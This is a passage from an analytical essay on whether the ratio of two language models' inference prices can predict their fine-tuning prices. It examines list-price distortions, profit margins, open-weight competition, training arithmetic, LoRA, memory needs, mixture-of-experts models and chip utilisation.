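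Google raised the output price of both Flash and Pro from one generation to the next but cut the training price. An inference price ratio above 1 can only predict an increase in the training price. Estimates from input prices are closer, but still 6.4 times too high for Flash and 3.2 times too high for Pro.

The estimate was more accurate for other changes of generation. For OpenAI's step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the error factor is 2.1. GPT-4.1 has an output price a fifth lower than GPT-4o's and the same training price, so the estimate would have been a fifth too low. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small replaced Inkling-Small at 0.83 times the output price and 0.87 times the training price, so the estimate would have been close to exact. In these last two cases the old and new models had similar prices, so a large error was unlikely.

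### Limits of the comparison

The 23 comparisons contain much less information than 23 independent tests. Four of them come from just four models at Fireworks, and the GPT-4 pair appears twice. Sellers also seem to watch each other's prices. Fireworks and Thinking Machines charge identical training prices for GLM 5.3, for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and, at the same maximum length, for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Google's training prices for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, $8 and $80, are the same as Microsoft's for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That could be a coincidence, or one company may have set its prices to match the other's.

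These are all list prices, which can differ from the seller's cost of running or training the model. If the ratio predicts them poorly, the seller may have priced one service unusually. Even if it predicts them well, it may not predict the cost of training an open-weight model on rented chips.

Different sellers can also charge very different prices for similar training. Together AI charges $40.00 per million tokens to fine-tune GLM-5.2, nearly three times what Fireworks and Thinking Machines charge to fine-tune its successor, GLM-5.3, even though Together AI charges the same for inference on both models. An estimate of the fine-tuning price can't be more precise than this variation between sellers allows.

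The estimate can only be checked for models that somebody already sells fine-tuning for, and those may differ from the models people most want to know about. Google lists a training price for Gemini 3.5 Flash but none for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which costs more to run. The ratio estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, starting from GPT-4.1, is $125 per million training tokens, but there is no published price to check it against.

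## What a list price says about the cost of running a model

The ratio estimate first assumes that the prices of two models differ by the same factor as the costs of running them. Outsiders can rarely check this directly, because AI companies publish prices but not what each model costs to run. A price includes the seller's profit and depends on how quickly the customer wants an answer and on any discounts. These distort the estimate only if they change the two models' prices by different factors.

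### One model, several prices

In November 2026 OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra, its leading model at the time, at four different prices per million tokens:

| Service | Input | Output | Multiple of standard price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch and Flex | $5 | $25 | 0.5 |
| Standard | $10 | $50 | 1 |
| Fast | $20 | $100 | 2 |
| Ultrafast | $60 | $300 | 6 |

Customers get the same model at every price. Batch and Flex, for customers who can wait, cost half the standard rates, according to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud spending. Fast mode runs about 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Pricing, API Cost, and Rollout*.

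Part of this twelvefold range comes from real differences in cost. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to generate a token, but one read can serve many customers at once. Suppose a machine rents for $36 an hour. If it serves one customer at 200 tokens a second, it generates 720,000 tokens an hour, at $50 per million. If it serves 100 customers at 50 tokens a second each, it generates 18 million tokens an hour, at $2 per million. Each customer waits four times as long, but the cost per token falls by a factor of 25. For the same reason, a model with few users can cost more per token than an equally large model with many.

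Part of a list price is a business decision. OpenAI lists Ultrafast mode for GPT-6.2 Astra at three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times from March 1. The cost of running that mode is unlikely to double overnight.

Mixing services can badly distort a price ratio. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 model, costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's price. The ratio is 100 for the standard, Batch and Fast services. But dividing Astra's Batch price by Luna's Fast price gives 25, and dividing Astra's Ultrafast price by Luna's Batch price gives 1,200.

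Even within one service, the ratio can depend on the kind of token. Companies charge less for cached tokens, the parts of a prompt that the model has already processed and the company has stored for reuse. GPT-6 Astra costs 5 times as much as the mid-range GPT-6.1 Sol for ordinary input and for output, but 10 times as much for cached input. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 60% lower than GPT-6 Astra for cached input and 20% lower for the other two, so it costs 4 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol for all three.

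The price ratio between two models can also depend on prompt length. Google Cloud doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts of more than 200,000 tokens, but charges the same price per token for Gemini 3.5 Flash at any length. The ratio of their input prices is therefore 1.3 for short prompts and 2.7 for long ones. The surcharge could reflect costs, since long prompts take more computation per token, but then it is odd that only one model has it.

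Temporary discounts change a model's price but not the cost of running it. Google is selling Gemini 3.7 Flash at an introductory price of $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output, half the standard price, by crediting back half of what customers spend. On January 1, 2027, the price will double to $1.50 and $7.50. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output price is $12, so the ratio of its output price to Flash's will fall from 3.2 to 1.6 that day, lowering any estimate that uses the ratio.

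Large customers may also pay less than the list price. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts together reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is under 4% of third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, so discounts of this size would barely change a price ratio unless they applied mostly to one model.

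Sales through other companies make it even harder to infer the cost of running a model from its list price. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that over 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them.

### When profit margins cancel out

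The gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct cost of providing a service, which for an AI model is mostly the computing. A model that costs $7 per million tokens to run and sells for $10 has a gross margin of 30%. In general:

price = running cost ÷ (1 − margin)

Dividing the stronger model's price by the cheaper model's gives:

inference price ratio = running cost ratio × (1 − cheaper model's margin) ÷ (1 − stronger model's margin)

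If the margins are equal, the last two terms cancel and the price ratio equals the cost ratio. Suppose one model costs $1 per million tokens to run and another costs $10. With a 30% margin on both, they sell for $1.43 and $14.29, and the price ratio is still 10. If the margin on the stronger model is 60% instead, that model sells for $25 and the price ratio rises to 17.5.

A difference between the margins on two models distorts their price ratio more when both margins are high. If a company earns a 20% margin on the cheaper model and 30% on the stronger one, the price ratio is 1.14 times the cost ratio. With margins of 80% and 90%, the same ten-point difference makes the price ratio twice the cost ratio.

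*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates OpenAI's gross margin over the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was its leading model. It puts revenue at about $6 billion and the cost of running the models at about $4 billion, for a margin of around 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%. If one model had a margin at the bottom of that range and another at the top, the price ratio would be off by a factor of 1.4, which is small compared with many of the errors found by checking against real fine-tuning prices.

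Sevilla and colleagues' estimate depends heavily on a reported margin. They had no direct figure for the cost, so they started from the reported margin of 33% for the whole of 2025 and revenue of $13.1 billion, which imply a cost of about $8.8 billion. They assigned part of that cost to GPT-5's four months in proportion to revenue and added $0.2 billion for other equipment. This method nearly guaranteed a margin of about 30%, and their result is wrong if the reported 33% is wrong.

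It is also an average over everything OpenAI sold, including older models and ChatGPT subscriptions, and it includes the cost of serving free users, who accounted for 40% to 50% of the computing. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that serving paying customers cost about $4.5 billion in 2025. That implies a margin of about 66% on the year's revenue, which is probably closer to what OpenAI makes on a token it sells. But we can't tell from either figure whether OpenAI's margin is higher on its strongest model than on its cheapest, and the ratio depends on that difference.

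Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing give more recent figures, from the company itself, but they leave the same gap. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026). In the third quarter the figure fell to $1.72, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private research firm Sacra. Computing and infrastructure therefore took up 48% of revenue in the second quarter and 58% in the third, which would leave margins of 52% and 42%. However, the spending includes training new models, so the gross margin on running existing ones must be higher. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a much higher margin of 85%, which must leave out most of that spending or cover only part of the business.

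If margins on individual models are close to 85%, the ratio estimate is less reliable than the 30% figure would suggest. Margins of 85% on one model and 70% on another would distort the ratio by a factor of two.

Running costs can also change while the model and its price stay the same. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts in the third quarter. Anthropic said this computing "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. The extra cost cancels out of a ratio of running costs if all of a company's models draw on the same mix of contracts, but not if a popular new model runs mainly on expensive chips rented in a hurry.

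Identical prices at different companies suggest, as they did for fine-tuning, that sellers watch each other's prices as well as their own costs. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 both launched at $10 for input and $50 for output. GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 both cost $2 and $10. All four models cost five times as much for output as for input.

### Open-weight models and competition

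The best evidence that prices track costs comes from open-weight models. Many companies can sell the same open-weight model, and its size is public, so researchers can compare price with size. Size is a reasonable stand-in for running cost in dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, needed prices for four sizes of Qwen3, a family of Chinese open-weight models. They took one company's price for the model with 32 billion parameters and scaled it down in proportion to size. They then compared the results with average prices at three other companies:

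| Model | Parameters | Scaled price per million tokens | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | $0.16 | $0.17 |

The largest difference is 6%, but a small arithmetic error and some rounding make the fit look closer than it is. Alazraki and colleagues assumed four input tokens for every output token. At $0.29 for input and $0.59 for output, the average price of the 32-billion-parameter model is $0.35, but they used $0.36. With $0.35 and no rounding, the scaled prices are 3% to 13% below the averages. That is still a close match, though it covers only three small models from one family.

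The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) covers a wider range of sizes. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that studies risks from AI. The analysis uses the lowest price any company charged for each of several open-weight models around the end of 2024. These prices were $0.03 per million tokens for models with 8 billion parameters, $0.20 for 70 billion and $0.90 for 405 billion. The largest model was about 51 times the size of the smallest and cost 30 times as much. The best-fitting line has a fixed charge of 3 cents plus 2 cents for every 10 billion parameters. Because of the fixed charge, price ratios understate the difference in size when one of the models is very small.

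Price follows size less closely for mixture-of-experts models. Three of the five in the analysis had prices typical of a dense model with a parameter count between their active and total counts. The other two were priced higher than is typical for a dense model of their total size. An estimate based only on active parameters would have been too low for all five.

Competition is the main reason to expect open-weight prices to stay close to costs. If one company charges $2 per million tokens for a model that costs $0.50 to run, another can offer the same model for $1 and take its customers. No other company has the weights to sell GPT-6 Astra independently of OpenAI, so rivals can offer only a different model, which customers may not consider a good substitute. A sole seller can keep its price well above cost for longer. It may be able to do this for its best model but not for a cheap one that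 competes with dozens of open-weight models. The stronger model would then have the higher margin, and the ratio estimate would be too high.

In practice, competition among sellers of open-weight models is far from perfect. The MIRI Technical Governance Team found prices from $0.20 to $2.90 per million tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and from $0.90 to $9.50 for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The ratio between the two models' prices is 4.5 using the lowest prices, 5 using the medians and 3.3 using the highest, which are all reasonably close to the size ratio of 5.8. But taking each model's price from a different seller could give a ratio anywhere from 0.3 to 48.

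Even the lowest price may be well above cost. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was among the cheapest sellers of its own open-weight models in early 2025. It reported a theoretical profit of 545% of its costs, a gross margin of about 84%, according to a version of *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* on the forum LessWrong. The true figure must have been lower, because the calculation leaves out discounts and counts every customer as paying for the more expensive model. A company may also sell below cost to win customers.

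The same analysis uses open-weight prices to estimate the markup on the original GPT-4. It assumes, partly from rumours about GPT-4's design, that the model cost about as much to run as a dense model with 950 billion parameters. The prices of the cheapest sellers of open-weight models imply that OpenAI charged about 18 times what GPT-4 cost to run. Together AI's prices imply 4.5 times the cost, and Microsoft's only twice. The analysis's overall guess is that OpenAI charged between one and ten times the cost. The true markup was probably towards the lower end, because running models had become cheaper between GPT-4's launch in 2023 and the date of these prices.

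There is no matching estimate for GPT-3.5, so this one can't correct the ratio of 30 in the 2023 estimate. But differences in margins could easily explain much of the error. If OpenAI had sold GPT-4 at 4.5 times its cost and GPT-3.5 at twice its cost, GPT-4 would have cost about 13 times as much to run as GPT-3.5, not 30 times. OpenAI later charged about 11 times as much to fine-tune GPT-4 as to fine-tune GPT-3.5.

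Margins may distort price ratios less if competition increases. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, thinks that AI companies are on course to become low-margin suppliers of a commodity. If every model had a low margin, the margins couldn't differ much. But some companies seem to make large profits on their models today, which suggests that this hasn't happened yet.

### Newer models that cost less

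It is tempting to treat price as a measure of how capable a model is, and to assume that a stronger model must cost more to fine-tune. Within one generation this usually works, as companies charge more for their better models. Across generations it often fails, partly because the price of a given level of performance falls every year. These are standard output prices from OpenAI and Google Cloud for some recent models and their successors:

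| Older model → successor | Old price per million tokens | New price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna → GPT-6 Luna | $1.20 | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra → GPT-6.1 Terra | $12.00 | $5.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.2 Astra | $50.00 | $40.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash → 3.5 Flash | $3.00 | $9.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash → 3.7 Flash (from January 2027) | $9.00 | $7.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite → 3.5 Flash-Lite | $1.50 | $2.50 |

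Four of the six successors are cheaper than their predecessors, and two are more expensive. A company may charge less because the new model costs less to run, for instance because it is smaller. In that case fine-tuning may be cheaper too, and a ratio below 1 is correct. But the company may instead have accepted a lower margin. The MIRI Technical Governance Team found that Amazon charged $2.86 per million tokens for Llama 3 70B and $0.72 for its successor, Llama 3.1 70B. The two models are the same size, so a fourfold difference in running cost is unlikely.

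Because prices shift so much between generations, the result of a ratio estimate depends heavily on which older model it starts from. An estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra can start from any of four older OpenAI models with a published training price:

| Starting model | Training price | Output price ratio to GPT-6.2 Astra | Estimated training price of GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $90 | 0.67 | $60 |
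| GPT-4o | $25 | 4 | $100 |
| GPT-4.1 | $25 | 5 | $125 |
| GPT-3.5 | $8 | 26.7 | $213 |

The highest estimate is 3.6 times the lowest, though all four use the same method and the same company's prices. Starting from GPT-4 suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra, a far more capable model, should be a third cheaper to fine-tune. GPT-4.1 is several generations old, but it is probably the best starting model because it is the most recent, so OpenAI's costs and pricing have had less time to change since its release.

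Price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of a task, because models need different numbers of tokens to complete it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries. A model that costs five times as much per token but needs only a third as many tokens is about 1.7 times as expensive per task. But stronger models don't always use fewer tokens. Alazraki and colleagues gave the four Qwen3 models search and coding tasks that take people from a few seconds to an hour. The larger models used fewer tokens on the simple tasks, but on the harder ones they often used as many as the smaller models or more.

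The price per token is the relevant price for fine-tuning, because a training file contains roughly the same number of tokens whichever model trains on it. But customers care about the cost of a finished task, so a company whose model needs fewer tokens per task can charge more for each token without losing customers. If GPT-6 Astra's price includes such a premium, the ratio of its price to a less efficient model's price is higher than the ratio of their running costs, and a fine-tuning estimate based on the price ratio would be too high by the same factor.

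## From running a model to training it

The ratio estimate also assumes that if one model costs ten times as much to run as another, it costs ten times as much to train per token. Training on a text costs more than processing it, but this doesn't change the ratio as long as the multiple is the same for both models. If training costs three times as much as inference for both, the stronger model still costs ten times as much to train. The assumption fails when the multiple differs between the models.

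### Two operations to run, six to train

To process a token, a chip multiplies each of the model's active weights by a number computed from the text and adds the result to a running total. That takes two arithmetic operations per weight, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations per token.

Training starts with the same calculation, called the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction. The software then works backwards through the model from the error in that prediction. In this backward pass, each weight takes part in two more multiply-and-add steps, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to calculate how the weight should change. That adds 4N operations, for a total of 6N.

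Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this count, and it has become the usual approximation. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, take 6N per training token and 2N per inference token as standard, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the factor of 6. For two dense models, the count gives:

| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | Ratio |
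|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (2N) | 16 billion operations per token | 140 billion | 8.75 |
| Training (6N) | 48 billion operations per token | 420 billion | 8.75 |

Both ratios equal the ratio of the models' sizes. If arithmetic were the only cost, and chips always did it at the same speed, the second assumption would hold exactly.

The count leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, also leaves it out because it typically took less than 10% of the computing. Attention's share grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention increases the count by a fraction equal to the text's length in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token). At a width of 4,096, attention adds under 1% for a 400-token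 reply from the furniture shop and 67% for a 32,768-token document. At a width of 8,192, it adds 33% for the same document.

Those widths belong to two real models with 6.7 billion and 52 billion parameters, a size ratio of 7.8. If customers mostly send short prompts but the fine-tuning examples are 32,768 tokens long, the inference cost ratio stays near 7.8 while the training cost ratio falls to 6.2. The estimate would then be 25% too high.

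Thinking Machines doesn't seem to price long examples model by model in this way. Raising the maximum length from 64,000 to 256,000 tokens doubles the training price of all three of its own Inkling models. The same change multiplies the price of four Qwen models by 1.8, though they range from 4 billion to 397 billion parameters. The surcharge therefore cancels out of the price ratio between two models in the same group.

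### What LoRA saves

LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, so the software doesn't need to calculate how each one should change, but it still has to carry the error back through them. Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning.

The added weights bring LoRA's computation slightly above two thirds of that for full fine-tuning. Their number depends on a setting called the rank. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 32, full fine-tuning needs 3 × 4,096², or 50.3 million, multiply-and-add steps per token. LoRA needs 2 × 4,096² for the original weights and 6 × 4,096 × 32 for the added ones, a total of 34.3 million, or 68% as many.

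Another technique saves memory by doing more arithmetic. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, which take a lot of memory to store. The software can discard these results and recalculate them later with a second forward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts training with this technique as four forward passes' worth of arithmetic instead of three.

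| Method | Operations per training token | Multiple of inference |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | just over 4N | just over 2 |
| LoRA with recalculation | just over 6N | just over 3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 6N | 3 |
| Full fine-tuning with recalculation | 8N | 4 |

These multiples cancel if both models use the same fine-tuning method. But larger models are more likely to run short of memory, so people may well use different methods for the two. If the cheaper model uses plain LoRA and the stronger one needs full fine-tuning with recalculation, the ratio estimate will be about half the real cost. It will be 1.5 times the real cost if the cheaper model uses full fine-tuning and the stronger one uses LoRA.

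Thinking Machines sells only LoRA training, so its training prices should be a little over twice its prefill prices if both follow the number of operations. The ratio is about 2.2 on nine of the 17 models that it prices for examples of up to 32,000 or 64,000 tokens, but this match may be luck, since the ratio ranges from 2.6 to 5.9 on the other eight. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B have the same number of parameters and the same training price, but prefill costs $1.86 per million tokens on the older model and $0.70 on the newer one. The ratio is therefore 2.2 for the older model and 5.9 for the newer one, and the number of operations doesn't explain the difference.

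It is also uncertain whether LoRA and full fine-tuning produce equivalent models. Thinking Machines, which has a commercial interest in the answer, found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave the weights with very different mathematical structures. These findings are compatible, since models with different structures can give similar answers on a test, but together they make it risky to treat LoRA and full fine-tuning prices as prices for the same product.

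### Reading the weights

Generating a token takes about as much arithmetic as reading one, yet companies charge several times more for output than for input. The main reason is the time that chips spend reading weights from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, treats the time per token as whichever is longer, fetching the weights or doing the arithmetic:

chip time per token = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ (batch size × memory speed)) and (2N ÷ arithmetic speed)

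The batch size is the number of tokens the chip processes each time it reads the weights. During sampling, each user adds only one token to the batch, because the model can't start the next token until it has finished the current one.

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, reads up to 3.3 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds. The chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. With a single user, the chip's arithmetic units are therefore idle over 99% of the time. The arithmetic takes as long as the reading only when the chip serves about 300 users at once.

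In training and prefill, the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can process all of its tokens together. A single 400-token reply from the furniture shop exceeds the 300-token threshold. Training and prefill are therefore usually limited by arithmetic, while sampling is usually limited by memory. Erdil estimates that prefill uses three to five times as much of a chip's arithmetic capacity as sampling on short texts does.

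This distorts the ratio only when the two models' batch sizes differ. If both sample with a batch of 100, each spends three times as long on reading as on arithmetic, and the factor of three cancels. But suppose there is enough demand for the 8-billion-parameter model to fill batches of 300, and only enough for the 70-billion-parameter model to fill batches of 100. Running the larger model then costs about 26 times as much per token, three times the size ratio of 8.75. Training it still costs 8.75 times as much, so the ratio estimate is three times too high.

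The ratio of running costs also depends on how many bits each model uses per weight. Companies often compress a model's weights for inference, and Erdil estimates that running Llama 3 70B costs $0.70 per million tokens with 16-bit weights but $0.23 with 4-bit weights. If a seller compresses only one of the two models, the ratio can shift by a factor of three without any change in how much arithmetic training requires.

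Erdil also estimates costs for Llama 3.1 405B, which is 5.8 times the size of Llama 3 70B. With 8-bit weights, the larger model costs 4.9 times as much to run. With 16-bit weights and a different assumption about how much customers value speed, it costs 14 times as much. Both figures come from a theoretical model that assumes the seller uses an efficient set-up, so real costs could vary more.

Some measurements exist for older models. Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues (2023), in *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs*, built copies of commercial models from their published dimensions and timed them on Nvidia A100 chips. The copies had no trained weights, because the values of the weights don't affect the speed. Multiplying each time by the number of chips gives a cost relative to the smallest of these four models:

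| Model | Parameters | Chips | Size ratio | Prefill cost ratio | Sampling cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 J1-Grande | 17 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic v4-s3 | 52 billion | 4 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| AI21 J1-Jumbo | 178 billion | 8 | 10.5 | 13.1 | 13.5 |
| OpenAI davinci | 175 billion | 8 | 10.3 | 13.6 | 17.1 |

The prefill ratio, based on 1,024-token prompts, is closer to the size ratio than the sampling ratio is in all three comparisons, though barely for J1-Jumbo. OpenAI's davinci and J1-Jumbo are almost the same size and use the same number of chips, but sampling takes 27% longer on davinci, while prefill takes only 4% longer. One likely reason is that davinci has 96 layers and J1-Jumbo has 76, and the chips must run the layers one after another for every token they generate.

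Input prices predicted fine-tuning prices better than output prices did, partly because input prices cover prefill, which uses the hardware in much the same way as training. Output prices also depend on how many people use a model and how fast the seller wants it to respond.

Long conversations widen the gap. To generate a token, the chip must read stored data about every earlier token as well as the weights. Erdil calculates that a 100,000-token conversation with Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, adds 36 gigabytes of reading per generated token. At $2 per chip-hour, that reading costs $6.06 per million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 stores the same information in about a sixth of the space, so its reading costs about a sixth as much. Training avoids the repeated reading because it processes the tokens of an example together. Two models' output prices can therefore differ partly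 because of how compactly they store a conversation, which has little to do with the cost of fine-tuning them on short examples.

### Memory for training

A chip running a model must hold the model's weights and some working data. For full fine-tuning, it must also hold a gradient for each weight, which records the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. It also holds optimizer states, which are running averages of past gradients. Thinking Machines notes that training software often stores the gradients and optimizer states at higher precision than the weights.

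In a common set-up, full fine-tuning takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages. LoRA needs all 16 only for the weights it adds. In Thinking Machines' experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, LoRA at a rank of 256 added 0.7 billion weights, which implies about 1% of the model's size at a rank of 32. With 1% added, the arithmetic is as follows:

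| Method | Bytes per parameter | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16 | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |
| LoRA | about 2.2 | 17 GB | 151 GB |
| LoRA on a model compressed to 4 bits | about 0.7 | 5 GB | 46 GB |

These are minimums. They leave out the intermediate results from the forward pass, whose size depends on the length and number of examples the chip processes at once. Compressed models also need some extra space for the numbers that convert the weights back to their original scale.

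The memory needed for full fine-tuning can differ a lot from 16 bytes per parameter. Hu and colleagues' figures for GPT-3 work out to the expected 2 bytes per parameter for LoRA, but only about 7 for full fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues ran short of memory on their models with over a billion parameters and switched to Adafactor, an optimizer designed to store less. A fine-tuner may also have to change methods when moving to a stronger model, and the ratio estimate can't account for that.

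Using more chips to get enough memory doesn't necessarily raise the cost per token. By the figures above, with 80 gigabytes per chip, full fine-tuning takes at least two chips for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one. If every chip stays busy, seven times as many chips do seven times as much work in an hour, so the cost per token still depends on how much computation each token takes. With LoRA on compressed models, either job fits on a single chip, but the larger model still takes nearly nine times as long. The number of chips affects the cost per token when some sit idle, or when a customer has to rent more than the job can use.

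### Mixture-of-experts models

In a dense model, arithmetic and memory both grow with the parameter count, N. In a mixture-of-experts model, arithmetic grows with the active parameters, but memory grows with the total parameters because any token might be routed to any expert.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists 975 billion parameters for Inkling, 41 billion of them active. Each token goes to 6 of 256 experts, plus two that every token uses. By the usual count, Inkling needs 82 billion operations per token for inference and 246 billion for full fine-tuning, the same as a dense model with 41 billion parameters. But at two bytes per parameter, Inkling's weights take up 1,950 gigabytes, compared with 82 gigabytes for the dense model.

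During sampling, the chips have to read the weights of every expert that any user in the batch needs. If each token picked its experts at random, one user would need 2% of the 256 experts, 32 users would need 53% between them, and 100 users would need 91%. With a few hundred users, the chips read almost the whole model for each round of tokens while doing only the arithmetic of a model with 41 billion parameters. On H100 chips, Inkling would have to serve about 7,200 users at once for arithmetic to take as long as reading, compared with about 300 for a dense model.

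Training easily reaches that number, since a batch of 20 replies from the furniture shop contains 8,000 tokens. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore be cheap to train even if sampling from it is expensive relative to its active parameters.

Erdil's estimates suggest how large this effect could be. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 37 billion active, costs $1.10 per million tokens to run in the set-up Erdil considers efficient. Llama 3 70B, a dense model, costs $0.27 on the same assumptions and at a similar speed for each user, so DeepSeek-V3 costs 4.1 times as much to run. But DeepSeek-V3 has about half as many active parameters, so training it takes about half as much arithmetic per token. Multiplying Llama 3 70B's training cost by the ratio of running costs would therefore give a figure for DeepSeek-V3 that is nearly eight times too high. The gap would be smaller if a seller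 served DeepSeek-V3 more slowly, in much larger batches.

Comparing two mixture-of-experts models is safer if they have a similar proportion of active parameters. Inkling has 3.4 times as many active parameters as Inkling-Small and 3.5 times as many in total, which may be why the ratio estimate is almost exact for that pair.

Active parameters are only a rough guide to training prices, even at Thinking Machines, which says it prices these models by active parameter count. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Inkling 2 Small both have 17 billion active parameters, but training costs $6.60 per million tokens on the first and $1.50 on the second. Total size can't explain the difference either, because Inkling 2 Small has more total parameters.

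Memory also makes the cost of renting chips rise in steps. Narayanan and colleagues used one A100 for models with 6 billion and 17 billion parameters, four for 52 billion and 100 billion, eight for about 175 billion, and 24 for 530 billion. Nearly tripling the size from 6 billion to 17 billion took no extra chips, but roughly tripling it again to 52 billion took four times as many.

Inkling's weights need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Servers usually hold eight chips, so someone renting whole servers would pay for 32. The compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes, which fits on eight chips. Full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter would take 195 chips, or 25 servers.

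For a small job, these steps can cost more than the arithmetic. Suppose a LoRA job needs two chip-hours of arithmetic, either on Inkling or on a dense model with 41 billion parameters, and that loading the model and preparing the machines takes half an hour. The dense model needs two chips for an hour and a half, or three chip-hours. Inkling needs 32 chips for about 34 minutes, or 18 chip-hours. Inkling's bill is six times as high for the same amount of arithmetic because its chips are idle during setup, which accounts for 16 of the 18 chip-hours.

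### Shared and dedicated machines

A company that sells access to a popular model can share its machines among thousands of users. When one user stops to read an answer, the chips work on another user's request. A fine-tuning job may instead have machines reserved for it, and the customer or the seller then pays for any time the machines sit idle.

LoRA lets training jobs share a model too. The original weights don't change, so one copy in memory can serve many jobs, each with its own small set of added weights. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* describes a service in which a pool of machines repeats a fixed cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update, and each cycle can include work from several customers. Customers pay only for the computing they use, but a small batch takes as long as a large one. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each job needs its own copy of the model.

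Sharing chips helps most when a job is small or a model is large. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, a post on the cloud company Beam's blog, Huynh (2026) estimates that for small models a customer could run alone, Thinking Machines' service costs two to four times as much as renting chips directly. Huynh considers the service cheap for large mixture-of-experts models and for occasional experiments, where a customer renting directly would pay for many idle chips.

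Differences in how busy the chips are can distort the ratio even when two models' arithmetic is proportional. Suppose the chips that serve a cheap, popular model are busy 80% of the time, and those that serve a stronger, less popular one are busy 40% of the time. The stronger model then takes up twice as much chip time, including idle time, for the same amount of arithmetic, so the ratio of running costs is twice what the arithmetic implies. If fine-tuning jobs keep the chips equally busy on both models, the training cost ratio still matches the arithmetic, and the estimate is double what it should be.

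This may explain some of the gaps between sellers' inference and training prices, but it can't be confirmed from their price lists, which don't show how busy the machines are. It would fit Fireworks' prices for GLM 5.3 Flash, which costs far more to sample from on the training service than on the ordinary shared one. It would also fit the small gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in Microsoft's old hourly rates, if those rates mainly reflected the machines a job occupied.

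The dedicated-machine explanation is less convincing because it can account for errors in either direction. At Together AI, the ratio estimate was too low, and dedicated machines could also produce that result if a fine-tuning job on the larger model tied up many more chips than it could use. A simpler possibility is that companies cut inference prices on certain models to attract customers but leave training prices unchanged. Data on how busy the machines are would help settle the question.

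### Reinforcement learning

Ordinary fine-tuning uses existing examples, so the model generates nothing. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material, which adds the cost of sampling. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes a loop in which the customer's software scores a batch of answers, the training machines calculate gradients and update the weights, and the updated model answers the next batch.

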